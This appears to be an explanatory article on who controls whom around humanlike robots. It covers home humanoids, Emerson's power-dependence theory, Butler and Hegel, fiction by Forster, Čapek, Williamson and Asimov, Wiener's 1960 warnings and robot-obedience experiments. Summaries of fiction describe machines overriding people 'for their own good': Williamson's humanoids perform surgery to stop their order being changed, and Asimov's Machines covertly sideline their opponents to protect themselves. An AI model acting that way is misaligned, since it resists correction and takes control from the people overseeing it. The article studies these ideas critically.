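# Who controls whom when humanlike AI robots operate: human dependence on machines and control over them

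## What it means for a person or a robot to be in control

Humanlike robots are machines with a body, face, voice or manner modelled on a person's. A humanoid has a roughly human shape, and an android closely imitates human appearance. For decades such machines were mostly found in laboratories and exhibitions, but in the 2020s companies began to offer them for factories, warehouses and private homes. This gave practical importance to the question of whether people direct these machines or the machines and the firms behind them come to direct people. Writers were already asking this in the nineteenth century. Since then psychologists have tested whether people obey robots, engineers have studied what happens to human skill when a machine takes over a task, and lawyers have argued about who is responsible for the damage. They all use the word "control", but not always in the same sense.

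### One household and the parties to it

Suppose a woman of eighty who lives alone rents a NEO, a humanoid home robot made by the American company 1X. NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, and 1X intends it to fold laundry, put things away and tidy up on a schedule that the owner sets. The rent is 499 dollars a month with a six-month commitment, after which, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, the customer extends the plan or returns the robot. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production and that it planned to ship the first robots to customers that year.

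Seven parties, if one counts the robot's own software, have some say over what happens in her kitchen:

- The woman gives orders by voice or through an app, draws up the schedule and marks the rooms that NEO may not enter.
- Her family may hold more of the controls than she does. 1X lets an owner steer NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, so if her daughter signed the contract, the daughter can walk the robot through her mother's flat.
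- A remote operator on 1X's staff takes over for chores that the software cannot manage. The operator sees and hears through the robot, though only in sessions that the owner has requested, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports.
- The manufacturer decides what NEO can do at all. 1X blocks cooking for the first owners, and it promises new abilities with every software update, according to The Robot Report.
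- Suppliers stand behind the manufacturer. Nvidia provides the computer inside NEO. 1X developed the AI model that moves the robot, but a maker that licensed its model from another firm would have one more company to reckon with.
- A regulator sets the conditions under which 1X may sell the robot and handle film from inside a home, and can change them.
- The robot's own software selects the movements whenever no person is steering.

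A neighbour who drops in for coffee has none of these controls and walks in front of the cameras anyway.

Some arrangements also involve cities, manufacturers and distributors. Barcelona has given 600 small social robots to older people and care centres, using 3.8 million euros from a European recovery fund. According to TechRider's *Roboți dansatori oferă companie vârstnicilor din Barcelona*, which follows a Reuters report, the robots have an American maker, a Catalan distributor and a camera that others can switch on remotely in an emergency. One recipient, a 67-year-old woman, values the robot largely because people behind it check whether she has fallen. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported in June that a company in Wuhan planned to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households free of charge, starting in the third quarter of the year.

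The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes humanoids as still far from useful in most homes, and as a danger to people with limited mobility if the machine trips and falls on them. The household above is an example meant to clarify ideas, and it doesn't show that many older people live this way now.

### Remote control and autonomy

Engineers have standard terms for some aspects of control, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021). ISO has drafted a new edition (ISO, 2025), which it lists as still under enquiry with its member bodies. These standards are voluntary, so they define terms for technical documents but don't change the law.

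In the draft, a humanoid is a robot with a body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human". In teleoperation, a human at another site controls the robot's motion in real time. The human may steer continuously or step in only when the robot gets stuck, as NEO's operators do. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing without human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees, and one can think of the degree as the share of a robot's decisions that its software makes without a person's instruction at that moment.

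That share changes within a single afternoon. NEO can open a door for a guest on its own. According to BGR, it can work unaided only on tasks of up to about 30 seconds, and for anything longer a person in a headset will often be moving the arms. BGR calls the remotely operated robot a very high-tech puppet. ISO similarly classifies a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device", because a robot must have some autonomy. NEO is still a robot under remote control, since its software can resume the work when the operator leaves. But someone watching it fold a towel cannot tell from the folding whether the software or an operator is in control. SMARTmania reports that 1X has therefore fitted light rings where the ears would be, which change colour while an operator is connected.

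Two entries in the ISO draft are more useful for understanding control than the definition of autonomy. One describes a semi-autonomous mode, in which the person's input and the program act together and either can override the other. A driver's steering may overrule the program, or the program may overrule the driver to avoid a collision, so a person can have their hands on the controls and still be overridden. The other entry separates the task program, which tells the robot what job to do, from the control program, which defines what the robot is capable of doing and how it responds. After installation, usually only the manufacturer can modify the control program. The woman in the flat can therefore ask NEO for tea at four instead of five, but she cannot give it permission to boil water if 1X has withheld it.

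### Command, influence and dependence

"Who controls whom" runs together three relations that can point in different directions.

Command is control through instructions that the other party carries out. Influence is a change that one party has caused in another's behaviour or beliefs, with or without an order. Dependence is how much one party needs what another provides, given how hard it would be to get it elsewhere.

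Different kinds of control do not always go together, as the home of Brian Marquis shows. Marquis, 59, of Durham, New Hampshire, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. He lives with his wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, and with Stretch, a wheeled robot that people have likened to a coat rack. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting the robot with money from the National Institute on Aging. According to the Los Angeles Times, it rolls into the living room several times a day and asks whether he wants to exercise. He says yes, stands up and follows a video on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

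Marquis can refuse, so the robot does not command him. It clearly influences him, since he gets up when he otherwise might not have, but people chose the purpose of that influence. His wife, Brenda, wrote to a professor for help because the couple could not find and recruit enough home care, and the professor's laboratory supplied the robot. The couple now depend on a robot that a research project, a public funder and a small manufacturer keep going.

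The same holds for the invented woman and her NEO. She may command it all day, and it may never change her mind about anything. But if nobody else can get her out of her chair, she still depends on the company that can switch the robot off.

### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, a sociological account of how dependence turns into power, Emerson (1962) argues that power belongs to the relation between two parties, and objects to treating it as a personal trait like height. The same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so saying that X has power is empty until one adds "over whom".

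Emerson's actors are persons or groups. The dependence of actor A on actor B, written D(AB), rises with how much A has invested in goals that B helps A reach, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals without B. For example, a worker with another job offer close to home depends less on the present employer than a worker whose only other offer is two hours away. Emerson uses the language of proportion, but he commits himself only to the directions of these effects and says that how they combine is an empirical matter.

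Write P(AB) for the power of A over B, meaning the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome. The theory then comes down to a pair of equations:

P(AB) = D(BA)

P(BA) = D(AB)

A's power over B, P(AB), equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A, P(BA), equals A's dependence on B. A's power advantage is P(AB) − P(BA), which may be negative. When it is zero, the relation is balanced, but both parties can still have power over each other. Two people who need each other desperately can make each other do much more than two casual friends can, even if both relations are balanced. Emerson measures the strength of the tie, or its cohesion, as the average of the two dependences.

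Two features of the definition matter for robots. First, power is a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather not do, so a supplier that has never made an unwelcome demand may still have great power. Second, power is not confined to the area where the dependence arose. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw him into crime.

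The actors in Emerson's equations have goals, and it is hard to name anything that NEO wants from the woman and could get elsewhere. The equations are therefore naturally read as relating her to 1X, which provides the robot she needs. She does have command over the robot, but that command does not appear on either side of the equations.

### The household's position in figures

In a hypothetical example, a household's robot costs 500 dollars a month, and the cheapest human help that would do the same work costs 1,800. The household could pay up to 3,000 and would do so rather than go without help.

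As long as human help is available, the household will stop using the robot if its price exceeds 1,800. The supplier can therefore raise the price by up to 1,300 without losing the customer. In general, the supplier can raise the price up to the cost of the best alternative or the most the household would pay for help, whichever is lower.

Now the last care agency in the district closes. The household wants as much help as before and the robot does the same work, but the limit rises to 3,000, so the room for an increase grows from 1,300 to 2,500.

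| Situation (invented figures, dollars a month) | Price at which the household leaves | Room above the present 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Human help available at 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,300 |
| Human help gone | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| A rival robot available at 700 | 700 | 200 |
| Human help at 1,800, but the household can pay only 1,400 | 1,400 | 900 |

The household also has some power over the supplier. Suppose the supplier spends 350 a month to keep the robot running and makes a profit of 150 on the contract. It would rather grant a discount of up to 150 than lose the contract, so the household's power over it is 150. The supplier's power advantage is then 1,300 − 150 = 1,150 while human help exists and 2,350 once it has gone. If there is a waiting list, the household's power falls to almost nothing, because the supplier can give the robot to the next customer. 1X claims to have sold its entire first-year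 capacity, more than 10,000 units, within five days of the launch in October 2025. The deposit was 200 dollars, so some of those buyers may still change their minds, but a company with such a long queue has little reason to fear losing one pensioner.

Dollars are a convenient but imperfect measure of dependence, for which Emerson gave no unit. Money misleads in the last row because the poorer household has less for the supplier to take but needs the help just as badly, and at 1,401 dollars it ends up with nobody to help. The 1,300 dollars is also an upper limit. A firm that charges everyone the same list price cannot raise the price for one household without driving off others that have cheaper alternatives, and contracts, consumer law and reputation also keep prices down.

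A supplier can demand data instead of money. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy a NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes, which he says the company needs to improve the robot. SMARTmania adds that sharing is optional and that 1X promises a working robot to those who decline. If a supplier ever withdrew such a promise, the household with an agency nearby could refuse and do without the robot, but the household without one would probably give up the data.

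The disappearance of human help is the most plausible part of the example. The Los Angeles Times attributes a deepening shortage of home care aides in the United States to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. In Spain, where nearly two million people over 65 live alone, TechRider cites estimates that twice as many care workers will be needed by 2030. Robots are arriving in the homes where people have the fewest alternatives, which by Emerson's formula makes them more dependent on the robots, and that dependence may grow with use.

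### How the weaker party can restore the balance

An imbalance of power can develop without anyone planning it. Emerson describes two children who are each other's only playmate and take turns at everything. A third child moves onto their street and befriends one of them. The befriended child now has someone else to play with, and he slowly begins to get his way with his old playmate, almost without anyone noticing.

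Emerson thought that unbalanced relations were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. Since dependence has two terms and the relation has two sides, there are four ways to move the relation back towards balance. The labels are his, and the household examples show what each way would mean for someone with a rented robot.

- Withdrawal: the weaker party comes to want less of what the stronger one provides. The woman decides that unironed sheets are fine.
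- Extension of the network: the weaker party finds other sources. She keeps a human helper for one morning a week, even at a higher price, so that there is someone to ask for more hours if the robot goes.
- Giving status: the weaker party makes itself more valuable to the stronger one. Emerson has prestige chiefly in mind, because it costs the giver little. A household that trains the robot well, or recommends it on television, has something of the kind to offer.
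- Coalition: the weaker parties combine, so that the stronger one can no longer play them off against each other. Owners could bargain as an association. A city that orders 600 robots is likewise a customer whose loss a maker would feel, although each resident then depends on the city.

Emerson distinguished these from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This can look like relief, but it leaves the balance of power unchanged. A family that hated the camera in March but no longer minds it by June finds the supplier's demand easier to accept. It still depends on the supplier as much as it did in March and is just as exposed to the next demand.

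In his view, coalitions also explain authority. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. Authority is power that a group both supports and limits. The same idea can be applied to a care robot. When it reminds the woman to take her pills, her doctor and family support the reminder, but nobody supports the robot if it recommends a more expensive subscription.

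### Where a robot's influence comes from

So far, the supplier has held the power. But a machine that gets a man out of his chair to exercise itself influences him, whoever pays for it, and Emerson's equations do not explain why he goes along. In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had sorted the possible reasons into five "bases" of power. Emerson believed that his notion of dependence covered most if not all of them. In *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) used the five bases to review research on robots and people. They found studies for each, although few of the researchers had used the word "power".

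Legitimate power comes from a role that the surrounding group accepts. Experimenters have cast robots as teachers, coaches, evacuation guides and museum guides, but more often as assistants or students, roles that give the person more power than the robot.

Reward power comes from being able to give people something they want, and coercive power from being able to punish them. One research group had robots offer people a gift, money or a joke, and the rewards generally made the robots more persuasive. The evidence on punishment is mixed. In one study, people made more mistakes when a robot punished them, and they complied less than with a human who did the same. In another, a robot fitness coach that spoke harshly seemed less friendly but made people exercise harder.

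Expert power comes from knowledge or skill, real or apparent, and referent power comes from qualities that make people like or identify with someone. In an experiment by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler, a male voice made a robot seem more knowledgeable, a short chin made it seem more sociable, and either feature made people more likely to take its advice. The two kinds of power also interact. In a later study, friendly conversation repaired people's trust when it came after a robot's mistake but backfired when it came before.

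Hou and colleagues use these cases to separate three aspects of power that researchers tend to merge. Adapting a model by the psychologists Susan Fiske and Jennifer Berdahl, they distinguish the source of power, the capacity it creates, and the effect when someone acts differently. In the Powers and Kiesler experiment, the source is the robot's voice and chin, the capacity is its potential to sway a listener, and the effect is the advice that people took. Most studies of robots vary the source and measure the effect but skip the capacity, which nobody can observe directly. Someone who looks only at effects will conclude that a robot has no power if nobody has yet argued with it, which is the mistake Emerson warned against.

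Definitions of power are awkward to apply to machines. If power is influence, it exists only while someone is influencing someone else. Many psychologists now prefer to define it as control over outcomes that the other party values. Hou and colleagues point out that under this definition robots could have power over people but people could have none over robots, because robots can control plenty that people value but value nothing obvious that people could withhold. They find this odd, and define power instead as the capacity to influence. They also count a person's complete control over a robot's behaviour as the ultimate form of power. Emerson's definition fits less easily with that claim, because it measures power by the resistance one party could overcome, and a machine that follows every instruction offers none. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters when someone argues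 that a household is in charge because its robot always obeys. The robot's obedience is evidence that the household commands it, but doesn't make the household any less dependent on the supplier.

Hou and colleagues raise a further difficulty without resolving it. Max Weber's classic definition makes power the chance of carrying out one's own will against resistance. Whether a robot has a will is disputable, and if it has none, the will must be that of a designer, an engineer, a researcher or the owner. When NEO suggests a glass of water in the old woman's flat at four in the afternoon, the will could be that of the daughter who filled in the schedule, the engineer at 1X who chose the friendly voice, possibly an operator whom the woman let in at three, or the woman herself, who asked for reminders last winter and has forgotten that she did.

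## Early arguments that servant machines would come to rule, 1863 to 1960

An argument that machines will end up in charge need not assume that they have a will. Samuel Butler made such an argument in a newspaper in 1863. He imagined the future rulers as calm beings without ambition, jealousy or wants, and thought they would come to rule because people keep the best of their useful things, copy them and arrange their lives around them.

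### Samuel Butler's argument

Butler, later known as a novelist, was then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there, and in December 1862 he published a dialogue about it in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin liked the dialogue enough to send it to an editor, according to the notes in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection. One speaker uses local animals to explain natural selection, saying that hunger kills the weaker cats and spares the strongest, much as a farmer's careful culling improves a flock.

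Six months later, in a letter to the same paper, Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the idea to machinery. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. The cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century led to the pocket watch, and the simple lever led to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had barely changed. Step by step, the argument runs:

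1. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best, so machines improve much faster than living things.
2. As machines improve, people rely on them for more, and more people spend their working lives building, fuelling and repairing them.
3. Anyone who cannot do without another party, and spends a lifetime looking after it, is that party's servant.
4. People gain from each improvement, so they will not stop.
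5. Therefore machines will come to hold the real supremacy over people.

Butler never defends the step from dependence to servitude, and some points in his own letter count against it. Machines need people to fuel them, mend them and above all build them, since they cannot reproduce on their own. If mankind died out, he writes, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. By Emerson's formula, such mutual need can leave power evenly balanced, with neither side the master.

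Butler answers that mutual need does not rule out domination. Many people in Britain would die if its farm animals vanished, yet people still decide when a sheep is slaughtered. He expects machines to treat people as people treat horses and dogs, kindly and for the machines' own benefit. But this comparison weakens his argument, because the farmer rules the sheep by choosing which of them will breed, and people make that choice for machines.

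Butler answered this in *Erewhon*, his 1872 satirical novel about a country that has given up most of its machinery. Three chapters reproduce "The Book of the Machines", the treatise by the professor who persuaded the country to do so. The professor argues that machines cannot struggle for existence themselves, so people do it for them. Anyone who fails to adopt the better machine and scrap the worse one falls behind a rival who does. The breeder still chooses, but competition forces his choice. The professor also answers those who feel safe because machines cannot reproduce without people. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee either, he says, yet nobody concludes that clover has no means of reproduction. People help machines reproduce in pursuit of profit, just as the bee pollinates clover in pursuit of nectar.

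The professor then counts the people who serve machines, including miners, coal merchants and the crews of the trains and ships that carry coal. He suspects that more people look after machines than look after other people. But he leaves out the employer. If a stoker puts down his shovel, the engine stops and can do nothing about it. The owner pays the stoker and can dismiss him, so a human being holds much of the power that Butler gives to the engine.

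Competition also limits the owner, because he would be ruined if he shut down his engines while his rivals kept theirs running. Butler's conclusion therefore survives only in a weaker form, in which people can stop their machines but cannot afford to. This may not amount to rule by machines, but it would be a real loss of human control. Writers in the 2020s returned to the idea when they considered how a society might hand its decisions to AI piece by piece.

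### Whether destroying the machines follows

In the letter, Butler demands "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. He argues that if this is impossible, that proves people are already slaves.

The reply fails because the same reasoning would make wheat the master of people, who cannot give up grain either. A need makes people subject to someone only if that party can use it to make demands, as a landlord who owned all the grain could. Otherwise, being unable to give up machines shows that people are vulnerable, which is a good reason to keep alternatives but a poor reason to destroy every machine.

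"The Book of the Machines" contains a thought experiment in which people lose every tool, all clothing, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. The professor expects them to be extinct in six weeks. Destroying the machines would therefore do the least harm early on, when few people see any danger. If people wait until their dependence is obvious, destroying the machines may kill them.

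The Erewhonians, the people of Butler's fictional country, stop short of destroying all their machines. They ban those in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling, and forbid new inventions. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* mentions the museum where they deposit and abandon their inventions. Even this partial ban leads to a civil war that kills half the population. The ban lasts because high mountains cut the country off from its neighbours. By Butler's own argument, a country with competitors across an open border would be at their mercy if it gave up its machinery and they kept theirs.

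Butler's premises support a more modest policy than destroying machines. If the danger lies in growing dependence, people need to be able to do without any particular machine, which means keeping skills, spare tools and rival suppliers. If competition makes that dependence grow, they also need an agreement that binds the competitors.

It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant any of this. He denied that the machine chapters of *Erewhon* were a joke at Darwin's expense, but in 1865, two years after the letter, he had also argued the opposite, that machines are extra limbs people have added to their bodies. On that view, a spade does not rule the gardener any more than his arm does. In *Erewhon*, a rival author makes this argument and loses the debate.

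### Hegel's master and servant

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had described a reversal between master and servant that did not involve machines in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge him as free and independent. They fight, and one gives in because he is afraid to die. He becomes the servant, and from then on the servant works on things and the master consumes them.

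In Hegel's account, the victory disappoints the master because he wanted acknowledgement from an equal and gets it from someone he treats as a tool. He also now depends on the servant's labour for his access to the world. Meanwhile, the servant has to restrain his own appetites and shape material that resists him. He can see his skill in a lasting form in the finished object, and this gives him an independence that the master only appeared to have. The servant goes on obeying rather than taking power, though he has become the one who knows how to do things.

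Part of this applies easily to machines. If people keep a skill only by using it, a master who leaves all the work to a machine loses the skill. He still needs the product, so he comes to depend on whoever or whatever can make it. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh builds on this in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015). He argues that the main danger of automation is that people will remain masters, whereas most warnings had been that they would become slaves. He expects them to be vulnerable because they need the machines, alienated because machines handle the world for them, and increasingly automatic in their own behaviour.

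The other part of Hegel's story, the servant's rise, has no counterpart in robots. A robot that loads a dishwasher does not fear death, want its owner's respect or come to know itself through its work. The reversal is complete only if somebody gains what the master has lost, and the obvious candidates are people. When a household forgets how to cook, the engineers who build and train the cooking robot become better at it. They also have wishes of their own and can refuse to go on. The analogy therefore fits the relation between owner and manufacturer better than the relation between owner and robot.

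Coeckelbergh himself objects that talk of masters and slaves treats technology as a separate party standing opposite people, although it does draw attention to power among people and to those who lose their jobs. The analogy also assumes that the master stops working. Someone who lets a robot cook on weekdays but cooks on Sundays may keep the skill, though only observation can show how much practice is enough.

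### Four ways to lose control in fiction

A story can make the steps of an argument concrete enough to check, though it is not evidence that something will happen. Between 1909 and 1950, four writers described people losing control to their servants, each in a different way.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They lose control of the Machine, although it has no plans and attacks nobody, because everyone who understood the whole of it died long ago and each technician understands only a small part. When the music begins to jar and the air turns foul, people complain, wait and get used to it. Then the Machine's repair equipment breaks down, and nobody can mend it. The authorities had already abolished the respirators that let people visit the surface, so they have no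 alternative left. A store of respirators and a few people who could use them would have saved many lives.

*R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are androids made of an artificial living substance. A factory on an island sells them by the million as workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. People stop working and then stop having children. A scientist at the factory secretly makes some robots more like human beings, and these lead a revolt that kills everyone except one builder. The revolt is possible because robots have already replaced people. By the time the robots have a grievance, they hold the jobs and the weapons, so human refusal no longer harms them and Forster's remedy would not have helped.

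The robots in Čapek's play still need humans for one thing, because they cannot reproduce and the secret of making them is in a manuscript at the factory. The besieged managers plan to trade it for their lives, but find that one manager's wife has burned it. The robots learn too late that they have killed the people who might have reconstructed it. Butler had taken comfort in the machines' need for human builders. In Čapek's play that need is real but protects nobody, because a dependent party holds back only if it knows it is dependent and the other side still has something to withhold.

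The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" (1947), by the American Jack Williamson, never rebel. They carry out their order to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take away tools and cars because tools can cut and cars can crash. They do all the work themselves and treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, who had seen his discoveries used in war, built them so that nobody could ever change their order. When he tries to stop them, he fails, and they operate on his brain too. The story's argument is that an order to prevent harm covers almost everything a person might do, that the humanoids decide what counts as harm, and that the order also requires them to prevent its revision.

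Present-day limits on home robots look slightly similar, since 1X also refuses, for safety reasons, to let the first NEO owners have the robot cook. But 1X set that limit and can lift it, and owners can still cook for themselves.

Isaac Asimov, who was writing robot stories in the same years, tried to build safety in through the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Because obedience ranks below preventing harm, a robot must refuse an order it judges harmful to humans. Whoever decides what counts as harm therefore also decides when people can command the robot.

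Asimov took this idea to its conclusion in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four great computers, called the Machines, manage the world economy, but small errors begin to appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delayed canal. The head of the world government suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines foresee such disobedience and adjust for it. They have extended the first law from single human beings to humanity. Because humanity needs the Machines, they must protect themselves, which they do by causing mild setbacks that take away their opponents' influence.

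Humans formally remain in command in Asimov's world. Officials can still reject a Machine's advice, but the Machine has already accounted for that in its calculations. Nobody suffers much, and Calvin approves. Williamson's characters at least know they have lost control, while Asimov's find out only because a specialist works it out for them. A reader who shares Calvin's approval has to trust that the Machines are right about what is good for humanity, which the people in the story have no independent way to check.

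### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

In May 1960 the argument moved from fiction to a leading scientific journal. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Because of this belief, many people concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and they dismissed Butler.

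Wiener's strongest example was a checkers program developed at IBM. The simplest game programs score each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then play the move with the highest score. A learning program also examines past games and adjusts the weights to match those associated with winning. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen which factors the program would consider but could no longer predict how it would weigh them.

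His main argument does not need a machine that is cleverer than people:

1. To prevent harm, people must be able to stop a machine and must know in time that they should.
2. A machine can finish its work before people understand what it is doing.
3. The purpose people gave it may differ from what they really want.
4. Therefore a machine can do serious harm while obeying its instructions, even if the off switch works.

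Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no sensation from them. The operator likewise needs information as well as strength to keep control. In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

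People keep control of machinery if they can notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is beyond repair, so slow reporting can be as dangerous as fast machinery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bottle factory of ordinary speed makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. An owner who sees the accounts every week has at most 28,000 surplus bottles when he finds out. An owner who sees them after 180 days has 720,000, although the factory runs at the same speed.

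A mismatch between a machine's purposes and people's matters most when the machine cannot practise on the real task. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while sacrificing the nation.

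Wiener also argues from slavery that owners cannot get what they want, a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and completely subservient. His example is the clever Greek slave in Rome, who must often have steered his duller master. The example is persuasive for a slave, who had wishes of his own, but a machine without wishes could steer its owner only in a weaker sense, when the owner follows its advice without being able to judge it. The Marginalian (2019) quotes Wiener's later warning to readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves will wait on them.

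Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered in September. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* abridges, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from rare malfunctions nothing comes out that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) added that AI was neither a myth nor a threat, and that some problems should "in all justice" go to machines.

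Samuel's reply answers Butler's rhetoric about a successor race, and any story in which a machine becomes conscious and develops desires of its own. It does not answer Wiener's main argument, in which a factory does exactly what its owner told it to do and the trouble comes from the instruction. Both men could accept every fact about Samuel's checkers program, including that he wanted it to win, that it derived its weights by his rules, and that he could not have predicted its moves well enough to beat it. Samuel's intention identifies him as the person to ask about the program, but it gave him no control over the next move.

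Samuel's "human programmer", whose intentions the machine carries out, can also be hard to identify when a team writes the program. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, the computer scientist Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted two kinds of software. A user who rejects a result from the algebra program Mathlab must, barring programming errors, disagree with a specific mathematical theory, which can be looked up. But governments and armed forces also relied on huge patchworks of programming techniques, written by teams, that rested on no theory anyone could explain. Weizenbaum mentions the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

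Wiener's argument would be supported by any case in which people had a working off switch and wanted to prevent the harm, but found out about it too late. A program that surprises its author supports him only in part, since a surprise need not do damage. Evidence that people's understanding of their machines kept pace with the machines' performance would count against him, since he names this as the condition for control. In 1960 his only real example was the checkers program, which had beaten people at the game but done no other harm. His other examples were imagined factories and wars, and fairy tales about magic that carries out requests too literally.

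Samuel's position is harder to test. A counterexample would have to be behaviour that did not come from a program, the rules applied to it, or a fault, and it is difficult to think of anything a computer could do that would qualify. The claim is therefore hard to refute, but it is little help in judging whether an operator can stop the machine in time.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) argued from the benefits of computers instead. Commenting on Wiener's 1952 paper, he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed so much to human progress. He quoted with approval Wiener's earlier, calmer view that the dangers of machines merely embody people's own stupidities. But these benefits are weak evidence that people control machines, since Butler had expected people to be better off under machine rule than before, like well-kept horses.

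## Experiments on whether people obey humanlike machines, 1966 to 2026

Wiener and Samuel argued over whether people could control a machine they had programmed themselves. Neither had evidence on whether people would lose control in a simpler way, by following a machine's instructions. The first hint that people might do this came in 1966, from a program that could not understand anything.

### ELIZA and the media equation

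Joseph Weizenbaum, who later warned about programs too complex for anyone to explain, wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the user had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to go on.

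According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, early users spent hours discussing their emotional troubles with ELIZA and thought a real psychoanalyst was typing. In Weizenbaum's own best-known anecdote, his secretary knew ELIZA was a program because she had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

So people can respond to a machine as if it were a person without believing that it is one. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made this into a general theory in *The Media Equation* (1996). *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the theory as the claim that people treat computers like real people. In one experiment behind it, people worked with a computer and were then asked how well it had done. They gave kinder answers when the same computer asked than when a second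 computer did, though they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

If people apply the rules of politeness to machines, they might also apply the rules of obedience. But being polite on a questionnaire takes little effort. To test obedience, researchers need to give people an instruction they would rather refuse.

### Keeping people at a dull task

The model for such tests is Stanley Milgram's work of the early 1960s. A researcher told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the researcher used a fixed series of increasingly insistent "prods". In one version, 26 of 40 people went on to the highest shock, according to The Psychologist.

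In 2013, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba kept the prods but replaced the shocks with a tedious task. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, describes the procedure. Participants renamed image files by hand from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. The researchers asked for as much data as possible, supposedly to train a machine learning system, but told everyone three times that they could leave at any time.

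Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the rest under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Anyone who tried to stop heard "Please continue. We need more data", and then up to three firmer prods. The session ended if they still insisted on stopping after the fourth prod. If they gave in but tried to stop again later, the prods started from the beginning.

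Of the participants instructed by the human, 86 per cent lasted the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those instructed by the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had suspected the robot was broken but had kept renaming files anyway.

These percentages would fit groups as small as 14 and 13 people, with 12 obeying in the first and 6 in the second. In a group of 13, a result of 46 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 23 to 71 per cent, so "nearly half" is a rough estimate.

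*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the experiment to other machines. In the study, 38 per cent of people worked to the end with a disc-shaped robot, 50 per cent with a computer server that had lights and a voice, and 46 per cent with the humanoid. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was acting autonomously. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people believe the machine has. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the body, but the results show no sign that a humanoid shape increases obedience.

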